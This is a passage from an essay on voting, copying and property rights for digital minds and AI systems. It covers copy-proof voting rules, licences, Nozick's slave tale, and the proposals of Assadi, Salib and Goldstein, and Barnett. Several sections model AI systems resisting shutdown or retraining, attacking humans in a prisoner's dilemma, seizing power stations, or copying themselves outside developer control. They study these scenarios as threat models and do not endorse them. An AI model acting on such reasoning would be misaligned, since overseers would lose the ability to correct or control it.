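An example with two options, *keep* and *tax*, shows why. Suppose a mind that has voted for *tax* adds a second vote for it. By the last condition, this extra vote can't improve the chances of *tax*. But the same vote could have come from another mind that also prefers *tax*, and by the third condition that mind can't make things worse for itself by voting. The second vote therefore changes nothing. The same is true of each further vote, so a hundred votes for *tax* against one for *keep* must give the same result as one against one. Since the rule treats both options alike, each wins half the time.

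In the three-clan economy, if 111 minds favour a tax and one opposes it, the decision becomes a coin toss. With more than two options, even a unanimous first choice can lose. If all 112 minds rank the same option first out of three, the draw leaves it out one time in three, so it wins at most two thirds of the time. With ten options, it wins at most a fifth of the time.

Weaker conditions help only a little. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) require only that a voter gain nothing by casting the same vote more than once, as loyal copies would. They prove that if voters may rank the options in any order, no rule without randomness can meet this condition, give voters no reason to abstain, and treat all options alike.

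A society can escape the coin toss by favouring one option in advance. It could keep the present division of hardware unless everyone votes to change it, or change the division whenever anyone asks. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a similar result for voters who choose any number of items from a list, when their opinion of each item doesn't depend on the others. If the rule treats the items alike and voters gain nothing by lying, each item must either pass with one vote or require everyone's. Opinions about hardware often do depend on the other items, since a mind might want either of two new archives but not both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters can hold any such opinions, no rule based only on their favourite combinations can treat the items alike, allow every combination to win and meet the paper's conditions on voting.

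Votes on a single number, such as a tax rate, leave slightly more room for rules that copying cannot exploit. Suppose each mind has a favourite rate and prefers rates closer to it. The society could set a default of 20 per cent and move away from it only as far as every voter wants. If all the favourites lay between 30 and 45 per cent, the rate would be 30. Extra votes could only bring it back towards 20, so nobody would gain from making copies. But clans A and B want no tax and clan C wants 45 per cent, so the rate stays at 20, and whoever chose the default has in effect set the rate.

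### False names in auctions

Auctions can have the same problem. Suppose two units are for sale under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which makes winners pay for the losses they cause other bidders. X needs both units and values the pair at 8. Y values the pair at only 2. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 2.

Y can instead bid under two names, each claiming that a single unit is worth 8. The claims total 16, so Y's two identities win. Without the first identity, the other bidders could get a value of at most 8. With it, the second identity appears to get 8, so the first appears to take nothing from the others and pays nothing. The same is true of the second. Y receives both units free, although X values them four times as much.

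Makoto Yokoo and colleagues introduced false-name-proofness in 2004 for such auctions. They proved that when bidders want combinations of goods, no false-name-proof auction can always find the best allocation. Auctions still do better than voting, because some reasonable false-name-proof auctions exist, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. A single price per unit removes Y's trick, because two identities pay twice as much as one for twice the hardware.

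### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's theorem assumes that additional votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer suppose that each voter has one free vote and pays for any others. Let c be the price of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule gives the leading side a winning chance of

½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1,

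as long as each side has at least one vote. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote means a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of four makes victory certain. An extra vote improves a side's chances by at most 0.15, so it is never worth more than it costs. In a large electorate the leading side is usually well ahead, so as the number of voters grows, the majority's choice becomes almost certain to win.

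For digital minds, c could be extremely small. The 45 per cent tax that clan C would choose if taxation were moderately wasteful takes about 179 units from each member of clan A. Suppose the tax lasts a year and a copy needs to run for only an hour to vote. An extra vote would then use up less than a millionth of what a member of clan A stands to lose. One side would need a lead of about 780,000 votes to be certain of winning. If a copy had to run at human speed for a year before it could vote, a lead of 90 would be enough, and clan C's actual lead of 88 would give it a 99 per cent chance of winning.

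This works only if each mind pays for its own extra votes. In a two-against-two tie with c at 0.15, two allies can each buy one more vote, which raises their chance of winning by 0.3 while each pays only 0.15. Clans could easily share costs this way. When Wagman and Conitzer redesigned the rule to withstand such groups, it became much less responsive. A side with 100 votes against 12 would win only about 82 per cent of the time. With c at 0.1 and each side's support between a third and two thirds, the minority's choice would win at least 40 per cent of the time in a very large electorate.

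Copies may also earn enough to cover their own rent, as the new members of clan C could in a competitive labour market. Making such copies wait a year to vote costs their clan nothing, so only the supply of hardware limits the number of votes.

### Waiting periods and tests of difference

Several proposals depend on the idea that a copy deserves a vote once it has become a different person from its original. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested giving copies the vote after a moderate delay, during which they would diverge from their originals. Another replied that designers could make ems that do not diverge, and that competition would favour such ems. A third thought a delay would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging just after it.

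In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". Individual rights require individuals who can be counted, and these beings may not stay separate long enough for that. An earlier post, *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), argued that individual rights may protect people from a being with an insatiable claim to resources but still fail when beings divide and merge.

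*New in Draft*, which contains an excerpt from the paper, imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates in time to register for the November elections. Making duplicates wait eighteen years to vote seems excessive, since they are already adults. Seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, would only delay the problem by a few elections. Limiting each mind to one division a year would still let the population grow a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, clan A's two members could fill their 800 units in the ninth year. Robo-Elon could also make his duplicates the day before a census, which would matter wherever districts get seats by population.

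The law must also specify how to measure a waiting period. If it counts calendar years, a clan can run its copies at a thousandth of human speed and use little computing power while they wait. After seven years, each copy would have experienced about two and a half days and would hardly have diverged. If the law counts subjective years, a copy running at 400 times human speed would qualify in less than a week, but it would need 400 units of computing power for that time, so the total computation would be the same as running at human speed for seven years. Subjective time is therefore the better measure, because changing a copy's speed doesn't reduce the computation needed to qualify. A clan with 800 units could still qualify about 114 new voters a year.

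Testing for difference directly is harder. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* thought that copies could too easily get around any rule requiring them to differ by a set percentage. Another warned that a program could pass a test of whether it shared the population's values while secretly opposing them. A further objection was that if a government specifies how copies must differ so that they vote differently, it might as well abolish the vote and set the policy itself.

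A less rigid scheme would reduce the weight of votes from minds that resemble one another. Let s measure resemblance, from 0 for strangers to 1 for perfect duplicates. A formula that statisticians use for repeated measurements would give n equally similar minds a total of

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

votes. If clan A made 800 perfect duplicates, they would have one vote between them. With s at 0.5 they would have two, and with s at 0.1 about ten. A clan could therefore gain votes by giving its members different hobbies, accents and memories while leaving their loyalties alone.

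Measuring resemblance only in political opinions would prevent this, but a hundred unrelated minds who independently favoured the same tax would then count as one. Repeated opinions would carry no weight, as in Conitzer's theorem. A useful measure would have to depend on why two minds agree, and finding that out would require extensive knowledge of their history.

One proposal in *Ideas wanted* would replace voting with a composite representative, to which each mind would contribute some of its memories. Whoever assembled the representative would merge duplicate memories, so copies with the same past would add very little. But a clan could manufacture unusual experiences to contribute, and the people who combined the memories would have more influence than any voter.

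### One vote for each original person

A society could instead assign votes according to a mind's origin. *3. Uploading*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that each original biological person receive one vote. Someone who uploads keeps that vote but shares it with any copies the upload makes, and with the biological original if the person survives the scan. Shulman and Bostrom also mention shared voting power as a possible remedy. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* points out that under such a rule the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

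Giving each clan one vote, however many members it makes, is neutral to copying. If each of the three clans descends from one original, each has a third of the total, however it uses its hardware. The effect on individuals is more troubling, because a member of clan A has half a vote while a member of clan C has a hundredth. The two members of clan A and six members of clan B could together outvote the other 104 minds.

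The imbalance could be far greater in a society that includes humans. Suppose the digital minds in the earlier example of eight billion humans and eighty billion digital minds are all ems copied from a thousand people who died when they were scanned. Allowing one vote per original would cut the ems' share from ten votes in eleven to about one in eight million.

The post extends its rule from votes to human rights and moral worth generally, which is much harder to defend. Unlike a vote, a right not to be tortured is useless when split in half. Splitting property also works badly when a mind needs that property to keep running. When a commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested that an illegal copy should take over its maker's rights, another asked what would happen to somebody who made 100 copies, each with a hundredth of a subsistence income.

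To cheat under this rule, a clan needs new originals rather than more copies. An AI system has no biological original, and the post offers this solution only for uploads. If each separately trained system counted as an original, a developer could train thousands of slightly different ones. Even among minds with parents, the line is unclear. *New in Draft* describes a continuum from exact duplicates, through ready-made adolescents with a few changes, to infants that blend two parents and mature slowly. A law that gave infants full votes and duplicates none would encourage clans to make minds that barely qualify as infants. The rule can deter this only if making a new original is roughly as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child.

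### Votes by speed or by hardware

Another suggestion in *Ideas wanted* was to weight votes by speed. A mind that runs at ten times human speed experiences a four-year term of government as 40 years, so it might deserve ten votes. A reply pointed out that this would give the rich more power if minds can buy speed. *New in Draft* asks whether a mind that runs at a tenth of human speed should get a tenth of a vote.

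As long as speed is proportional to hardware, copying does not change a clan's total votes under this rule. Clan A has 800 votes whether it runs two fast minds or 800 slow ones. Near the limits of the technology, however, speed rises more slowly than hardware, so a clan can gain votes by splitting a fast mind into slower copies. If a mind needed 800 units of hardware to run at 400 times human speed, it could double its votes by splitting into 800 copies.

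Votes weighted by speed would depend on the hardware a mind uses, while votes weighted by ownership, like a shareholder's, would depend on what it owns. When clan C's copies rent all the spare hardware, the clan runs 1,188 of the economy's 1,200 minds and would have 99 per cent of the votes by speed but only 8 per cent by ownership. Under voting by speed, landlords who expected a tax on hardware would have a reason to leave machines idle before an election, and tenants would have a reason to rent extra speed. Averaging each mind's speed over the whole term would make both tactics more expensive.

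Voting by ownership is harder to manipulate. A clan can hide hardware to avoid a tax, but it would lose votes by doing so, and it can't claim machines it doesn't have for long, because they would do no work. The danger is that a clan can use its votes to gain hardware, which brings more votes. With 67 per cent of the votes, clan A could transfer clan B's hardware to itself and hold 92 per cent at the next election.

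### Licences to copy

A society can keep equal votes if it controls how many new voters appear. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital minds to humans who could produce a baby every few minutes. Such humans would probably accept limits on reproduction, if only to keep a basic income affordable, and similar limits on copying could protect elections.

Licences would have to apply to every machine able to run a mind. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* predicted either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government would suppress brutally. The commenter compared this to software piracy in which the pirated software is people. Bostrom and Shulman think inspection need not end privacy, because a digital inspector could examine a private computer, report only whether it found a crime and then discard its memories. People would still have to trust whoever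 built the inspector.

Punishment may deter digital minds less than usual. Bostrom and Shulman observe that minds made to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal do not fear personal penalties, so the law may need to target the goal or the maker. For example, if an illegal copy takes over its maker's rights, a maker who cares only about the clan's success loses very little. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though the copies have the same moral status as anyone else. Taking away their votes removes the reason for making them, but it also penalizes the copies for something their maker did.

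If an elected government issues the licences, the current majority decides who can add voters. Clan C could refuse every application from clan A and keep its 89 per cent share indefinitely. Issuing the same number of licences to each mind would also preserve the current shares, while issuing the same number to each clan would gradually bring the clans' shares closer together. Whoever writes the licensing rules must therefore still choose between counting minds and counting clans.

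### What a society could count

A society cannot let minds copy themselves freely, give every copy a full vote and also keep hardware from determining who wins.

A society that counts minds equally must restrict copying. This interferes with reproduction, which liberal societies have usually left to individuals, and the restriction falls entirely on digital minds if humans may still have as many children as they like. Shulman and Bostrom's best reply is to ask whether humans would accept the same rule for themselves if they could reproduce in the same way. If they would, the law discriminates by method of reproduction rather than by kind of mind. This answers the objection to the restriction itself, but it doesn't justify letting the clan of copies that was largest when copying stopped keep its majority.

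Allocating votes by hardware owned allows free copying and requires no decision about who is a separate person. But it gives the most votes to the minds who least need protection, and none to a mind that owns nothing. One can reply that equal votes with free copying lead to the same distribution of power anyway, after forcing everyone to give up speed to make more voters. That is a good argument against combining equal votes with free copying, but not against rules that restrict copying or share votes among copies. Hardware voting is easier to defend for limited questions, such as how much owners should spend on a shared power supply, where each owner's costs and benefits are roughly proportional to the hardware it owns.

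Counting clans lets minds copy as they wish without weakening the votes of anyone outside the clan. But two minds who separated fifty years ago may share only a distant past, and each has less than a full vote because of one earlier person's decision. *New in Draft* gives the example of a duplicate who stays at home while her original works as a scientist. If the duplicate has no vote, she isn't the original's equal. The best reply is that the earlier person chose to divide their vote, much as parents with many children choose to divide an estate. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two copies can be more alike than a person and their much younger self. Both replies are persuasive for recent copies but weaken as the copies' lives diverge.

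The society could let each copy's share grow towards a full vote over several decades. Clans would then gain votes by copying early, so the society would still need a limit on copying, though a looser one. Even strict clan voting requires control over the creation of new originals, particularly AI systems with no human ancestor. Only hardware voting needs no public authority to decide which new minds count, because it gives control to those who already own the machines.

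## Property rights for digital minds and their protection against majorities

However a society counts votes, it has to decide whether a majority may take away the hardware a mind runs on. That depends on how strong the mind's claim to the hardware is. Nobody should be able to vote the hardware away if the claim is like a person's claim to their own body, but if it is like a claim to land, a government may tax the hardware, regulate its use and sometimes buy it against the owner's wishes.

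### Hardware as a body and as land

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own their bodies from the start but come to own land only by working on it, and only if they leave enough, and as good, for others. Hardware that runs a mind is like land in that somebody acquired it and others could use it, but it is also like a body because the mind cannot think without it.

Suppose clan C's majority passes two laws. The first slows clan A's two members from 400 times human speed to human speed and takes their 798 spare units. The second stops them, stores their states and takes the last two units. If hardware is like a body, the first law resembles drugging people to slow their thinking, the second resembles putting them in a coma, and no payment would make either law acceptable without their consent. If hardware is like land, both laws are compulsory purchases, which most legal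 systems allow for a public purpose at a fair price.

The comparison with land fails for the second law because a stored mind can do nothing until somebody restarts it. A farmer who loses a field can still spend the compensation, campaign for the field's return and sue the government. If the majority promised to make up the lost time later, the mind could not enforce that promise while it was stored. Even if the promise were kept, and the mind ran at twice its old speed for ten years after ten years in storage, it would recover the subjective time it had lost, but its friends and customers would have spent the first ten years without it.

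The comparison with a body fails for the first law because it would exempt all 800 units from any tax. If a mind's hardware is its body, a copy that rents a unit from clan A would own that unit as soon as it moved in, so clan A would stop renting to anyone. An owner could also exempt any amount of hardware from tax by filling it with copies.

It makes more sense to separate a mind's right to keep running from its ownership of a particular machine. The first is like a right to bodily integrity, and the second is like owning a house. A government could take the machine without harming the mind if it first moved the mind to an equivalent machine. On this view, clan C's second law is an assault, while its first is a very heavy tax that may or may not be fair.

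Even a moderate tax would have to respect the right to keep running. The 45 per cent tax that clan C might choose would slow its own members to just over half human speed until their share of the revenue arrived, so the government would have to collect from the richer clans first. Human speed is also an awkward minimum for the right to guarantee. A mind that has always lived among others at 400 times human speed would lose its work and its companions if a law slowed it alone to human speed.

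### Nozick's slave and his many masters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick told a "Tale of the Slave" in nine stages. At first a brutal master beats the slave at will. The master then becomes kinder, punishes him only for breaking rules, and divides things among all his slaves according to need and merit. Later he gives them four days a week to themselves, and then lets them work for wages in the city if they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He can still call them back and forbid dangerous activities.

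The master then hands these powers to his other 10,000 slaves, who decide by vote how much to take and what to forbid. Later they let the slave argue with them, then break ties, and finally vote along with them, which changes the result only when they are evenly split. Nozick asked which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

The story fits clan A closely. Three sevenths is about 43 per cent, and clan C would choose a tax of 45 per cent. Clan A's two members can vote, but their votes can change the result only if 55 or 56 of the other 110 minds support a proposal, which never happens if clan C votes together.

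A defender of voting can reply that by the last stage nobody is anyone else's master, because all 10,001 people have one vote each and must obey the result. This is a good answer to the charge that majority rule places one person above another, but it does not address Nozick's worry about how much of a person's life the group may decide. A majority that allocates computing power may vote on whether a digital mind will be awake tomorrow, which human majorities do not normally decide for their fellow citizens.

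The story also counts against large private owners. Suppose the master sells his powers to 10,000 landlords, and a mind with no hardware may rent from any of them. No landlord rules it, and it can leave one for another. But if each charges its entire wage, as landlords did once copies had filled every spare unit, its only choice is which landlord to pay. Nozick defended large holdings on other grounds, arguing that people may keep whatever they acquired justly and by voluntary exchange. The story is a better argument for giving every mind secure control of enough hardware to run than for leaving clan A with 800 units.

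### Why owners might protect one another

Moral arguments help a minority only if the majority listens to them. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, relies on self-interest instead. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. To reduce the risk that AI systems will one day rob and kill humans, he proposes to let them own property. His argument has four premises:

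1. When a society takes everything from one group, other owners fear that they will be next.
2. Frightened owners and workers invest and work less, so there is less for anybody to buy.
3. AI systems that own property would suffer from this along with everyone else.
4. No single system will be strong enough to take everything and manage without the rest.

AI systems would therefore have reason to leave human property alone even after human labour had become worthless. Assadi compares this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to divide that property among themselves, and they would win any war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards.

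In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse. The confiscation was also an extreme case. Assadi calls property extremely secure in the Nordic countries, which tax heavily. His argument could protect clan A from losing everything, but it gives little protection against a 45 per cent tax.

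In the three-clan economy, once copies fill every spare unit, clan A's 800 units earn it 1,600 credits a year. Seizing clan C's 100 units would raise that to 1,800, unless the seizure frightened everyone else into working or investing less. A fall of one ninth in what hardware earns would cancel the gain. If clan A also took clan B's 300 units, it would earn 2,400, and only a fall of a third would cancel the gain. The risk of such a fall therefore deters a clan less if it can take everything at once.

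Filan also objected that a clan that took its neighbours' hardware could replace their frightened workers with its own copies, which a human conqueror of Alaska could not do. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so threatened minds could wreck their data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought owners would make valuable hardware harder to break. An argument from Bostrom and Shulman also supports Filan. They note that killing a human population destroys a country's production, while hackers who replace a digital population and leave its hardware intact can take over that production.

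AI systems might also decide to take property only from those who no longer do useful work. Assadi replied that newer systems will make today's workers obsolete in turn, so the rule would threaten anyone who expects to stop being useful. Even if the best systems never became obsolete, they would buy labour from weaker ones, who could strike or demand higher wages. His answer is persuasive as long as nobody knows which generation will be the last. If AI design reached a limit, as Filan suggested it might, no newer systems would replace the final generation, though Assadi thought changes in management and fashion could still make some of its members obsolete.

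Assadi expects wages to have another benefit, which is giving companies a commercial reason to learn how to give AI systems the goals they want. If the systems can keep what they earn, a company will recover its training costs only by building systems that willingly repay them. Filan objected that a company able to do this could make its systems do anything else it wanted, so humans would not need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed that this would be true if the ability were certain to last, but he expects the values of AI systems to drift as some are copied more than others. He would also accept a compromise in which the developer owns a share of each system's earnings. A system designed to hand over all its wages would have a legal right to them but no practical benefit from that right.

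### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*. They treat humans and AI systems as two players, each with its own goals. Under present law, a company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain an AI system with unwanted goals, and a capable system has a strong incentive to resist. Each player can attack, which means permanently disabling the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each pair below, the first number is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

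| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring the attack. If humans do not attack, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 from peace.

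Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make AI systems work for them, but on better terms, with AI systems getting 1,500 and humans 3,500. AI systems would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000. This solution depends heavily on the numbers, because humans must give AI systems more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could meet both conditions. AI systems would also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

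"AI Rights for Human Safety" recommends giving AI systems private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI system might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the paper's model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

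| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Once humans grant digital minds rights, neither side gains by attacking a partner that intends to trade. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so peace also requires trust. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would itself signal that humans intend to trade.

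The sums do not include discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would only mean that more exchanges are needed, but this holds only for small discounts. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, both sides could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. With one a week, the limit is about 3 per cent a year, and at higher rates no number of exchanges would be enough. A risk that the partner will become obsolete has the same effect as discounting.

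Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant 300 dollars, because doing them herself would cost her 500 dollars in earnings. Similarly, an AI system short of computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because human workers would not use any of that computing power. If energy were the scarce resource, humans would compete with the system for it, and the system would do better to seize the power stations.

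This reasoning is little help to an emulation or an outdated AI system, because such a mind uses computing power that newer minds want. A newer edition that can do more work on the same unit gains nothing by hiring the old one to work there. The old mind can lease out or sell its unit, but after a sale it has nothing left to trade. Assadi's argument covers the old mind better, because it does not require anyone to buy that mind's labour.

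Matthew Barnett's case for economic freedom in *Consider granting AIs freedom* also starts from a conflict of goals. He expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek autonomy, perhaps by copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control or by persuading humans to let them own property, make contracts and sue. A lawful way to pursue their goals, he argues, would give them less reason to escape. This works only for goals that money can serve. Assadi points out that a system that wants paperclips could take a job and buy them, while one with a murderer's goals would rebel whatever rights it had.

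### Who might lose their property anyway

Assadi considers several rules that could replace universal property rights. If one AI system could defeat everyone else, it could keep everything for itself. He thinks this would require software that improves itself at an accelerating rate. Improvement accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. Assadi puts the chance that this has been true recently at perhaps a half, but he gives an explosive acceleration only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to support it. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

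A group of AI systems might also agree on new property rules that excluded humans. Assadi thinks they would struggle to act together, because each would have secrets and none could easily prove that it would keep its word. Showing each other their code would not prove it, since even the systems cannot fully understand their own neural networks. He adds that better organisation does not usually lead to robbery when both sides share a legal system. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his stock.

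His main counterexample is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from a people who had no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans are safer if many kinds of AI system enter the economy gradually. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would give them a common cause against humans, as slavery did for the enslaved in past revolts.

Even if human property survived the change, humans might live entirely on rent and dividends, and Assadi's proposal allows for this. They could not strike, because nobody would need their work, and a single change of law could take away their whole income. Bostrom and Shulman worry that such changes could be frequent. If wars, revolutions and confiscations came as often in the subjective time of fast minds as they have in human history, a human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them.

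If a digital society ran at a thousand times human speed and had one wave of confiscation per century of its own time, humans would face a wave every five weeks, or 500 in 50 years. To have a nine-in-ten chance of keeping their property through all 500, they would need a 99.98 per cent chance of keeping it each time. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and protection. Slow digital minds would need the same, including clan C's members if they shared a world with clan A.

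### Property without the vote

Companies already have the rights that Salib and Goldstein would give to AI systems. The two make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should also vote, and they would not give AI systems the right to reproduce freely, improve themselves or keep their affairs fully private. Under this package, clan A could own all its hardware but would need permission to run a third mind on it. Mass-produced voters would not be a problem, because copying would require permission and the package does not give copies votes.

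But owners without votes depend on other people's restraint. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a human government could tax AI systems so heavily that their property meant little. They take some comfort from the fact that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote but seldom face such extreme taxes, because these would destroy the benefits of trading with them. A commenter on *Beyond control*, a forum post, asked why human lawmakers would not simply confiscate AI systems' wealth. Another replied that, according to the model, humans would gain more from continued trade. However, the model compares trade with all-out war, and a tax can take a large share while trade continues.

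The tax formula from the discussion of majority decision gives a rough estimate of the share a majority would take. Voters who owned none of the taxed hardware would choose a rate of 1/a, where a measures how costly taxation is. They would take everything if a were 1, and half if a were 2, though half of that would be wasted. Foreign companies do better partly because they can leave, which makes taxing them costly. A digital mind can leave only by copying itself to a machine abroad, so a law that restricts copying could also remove its best defence against taxation.

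Past owners without votes have had mixed success in keeping their property. New York gave married women the right to own property in 1848 but did not let women vote until 1917. But these women had husbands and fathers who voted, and digital minds might have no such allies. The Cherokees made treaties with the United States and adopted the farming methods it had encouraged, but the government still removed them from their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that the removal hurt Americans because other tribes stopped trusting American offers. Salib and Goldstein recount that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. In both cases, the harm to the wider society did not stop the people who gained from the seizure.

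The danger grows if voters expect to lose their advantage. Salib and Goldstein describe how a declining power may attack a rising one while it still can. Voters who saw digital minds becoming richer every year would have a similar reason to confiscate their wealth early. The right to vote would help a large group of minds with modest holdings much more than clan A's two members, who would lose most elections anyway, so the proposal to withhold votes would harm the large group most.

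### Liability and the case against personhood

Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, opposes legal personhood for AI systems on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI. He distinguishes a thin form of personhood, which lets companies own property, make contracts and sue, from a thick form, which includes votes and free speech. Much of his argument is about the danger of mass-produced voters and speakers. That is a strong objection to giving every copy a vote, but a weaker one to letting a clan of copies own hardware, because copying does not increase what the clan owns.

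Brakel also objects that a company could set up an AI system as a separate legal person with its own property, let it take dangerous risks and allow it to go bankrupt when something went wrong. If the system owned 10 credits' worth of hardware and caused 1,000 credits' worth of harm, its victims could recover only 10. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance or by keeping the company liable as well. Brakel also doubts that fines or the threat of a shutdown would deter an AI system as they deter a person. Deterrence is a serious difficulty with present systems, whose goals may be inconsistent, but less so with minds that have projects of their own and need hardware to pursue them. Assadi would give property only to systems with reasonably persistent goals, and thinks it makes little sense for the systems available when he was interviewed.

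### The legal position in 2026

An AI system in 2026 is the property of a person or company. Salib and Goldstein explain that its owner may copy, restrict, alter or delete it, and that courts will protect the owner's right to do so. The system cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may keep anything it earns.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that exclude AI systems from legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and forbidding them to own property. Such bans have public support. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

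In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Brakel notes that Milei acknowledged real risks in letting AI systems use independent judgement in unpredictable settings. Such a corporation would not necessarily protect the mind that ran it. Even if the corporation owned the hardware, someone else might own its shares and could replace the mind with a newer version.

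A ban on legal personhood for digital minds would still allow some forms of protection. Many legal systems let people leave money in trust for a pet, and the trustee must spend it on the animal even though the animal owns nothing. A similar trust could hold a unit of hardware for a digital mind. The mind would depend on the trustee's honesty and on someone else's willingness to enforce the trust in court.

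### Binding the majority

If digital minds gain property, a constitution could protect it from ordinary votes. Constitutions already protect people and property differently. Germany's protects human dignity even from amendment, while the US constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. A constitution for digital minds could make the right to keep running unamendable but let the government take spare hardware at a fair price.

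Time limits on amending property rights are harder to set when minds run at different speeds. A clause that nobody may amend for 50 years would bind a human for most of an adult life, but a mind running at 400 times human speed would live under it for 20,000 subjective years. A delay long enough to protect slow minds from sudden confiscation could leave fast minds under a law that no longer suited their society.

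Constitutions often require a supermajority for amendments, but copying can defeat that protection too. Suppose amendments need nine tenths of the votes and clan C has 100 out of 112, or about 89 per cent. Clans A and B can still block an amendment. If clan C then copies eight of its members, it has 108 votes out of 120, exactly nine tenths, and can amend the constitution alone. The constitution would therefore have to protect the rules on copying as firmly as it protected property.

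Human officials can also ignore a constitution. Bostrom and Shulman suggest having purpose-built AI systems, which they call treaty bots, enforce it. Designers could copy a treaty bot exactly, so its commitment need not weaken from one generation to the next. Rival clans might build the bot together and check that it was fair, but a less skilled clan could miss a hidden flaw. That clan could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, if it knew how to build a capable enough bot.

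Such an enforcer would need hardware and the power to stop other machines, so whoever controlled it could seize everything. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous security force. They also point out that the same technology could enforce tyranny as reliably as minority rights, and they advise against making too many permanent choices early. That advice is hard to reconcile with permanent protection. A society might permanently guarantee digital minds the right to keep running but review at fixed intervals how spare hardware is divided, since mistakes about spare hardware are easier to correct.

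A society might also protect property by shaping its voters. Bostrom and Shulman prefer creating minds whose wishes do not clash strongly with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will be powerful. A mind content with one unit of hardware would not want to take anyone else's. But an owner could use such minds to block a tax while giving up little hardware. If copying were legal and every copy could vote, clan A could use 88 of its 800 units to run 88 contented minds who opposed the tax. Clan C would then have 100 of the 200 votes, which is not a majority, and clan A would give up 11 per cent of its hardware instead of losing 45 per cent to the tax.

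The new voters' approval would be little evidence that clan A deserved its hardware, and it might not last if Assadi is right that values drift as minds copy and change. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to avoid creating minds that would want to rob others than as a way to create supporters for the present owners.

Owners would also have to accept the inspection of private computers that Bostrom and Shulman call for, because an owner could secretly imprison, torture or copy the minds inside. Stealing a file that contains a mind could amount to kidnapping. A powerful mind might also create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them. Looking for these victims would mean searching the mind itself, which is more intrusive than inspecting a data centre.

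Inspection would also make confiscation easier, because owners could no longer hide hardware from the tax. If inspection halved the cost of taxation in the three-clan economy, lowering a from 2 to 1, clan C's preferred tax would rise from 45 to 91 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which reports crimes and forgets everything else, could avoid this problem if the law also barred it from reporting what each mind owned.

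## Equal shares, need and a guaranteed minimum

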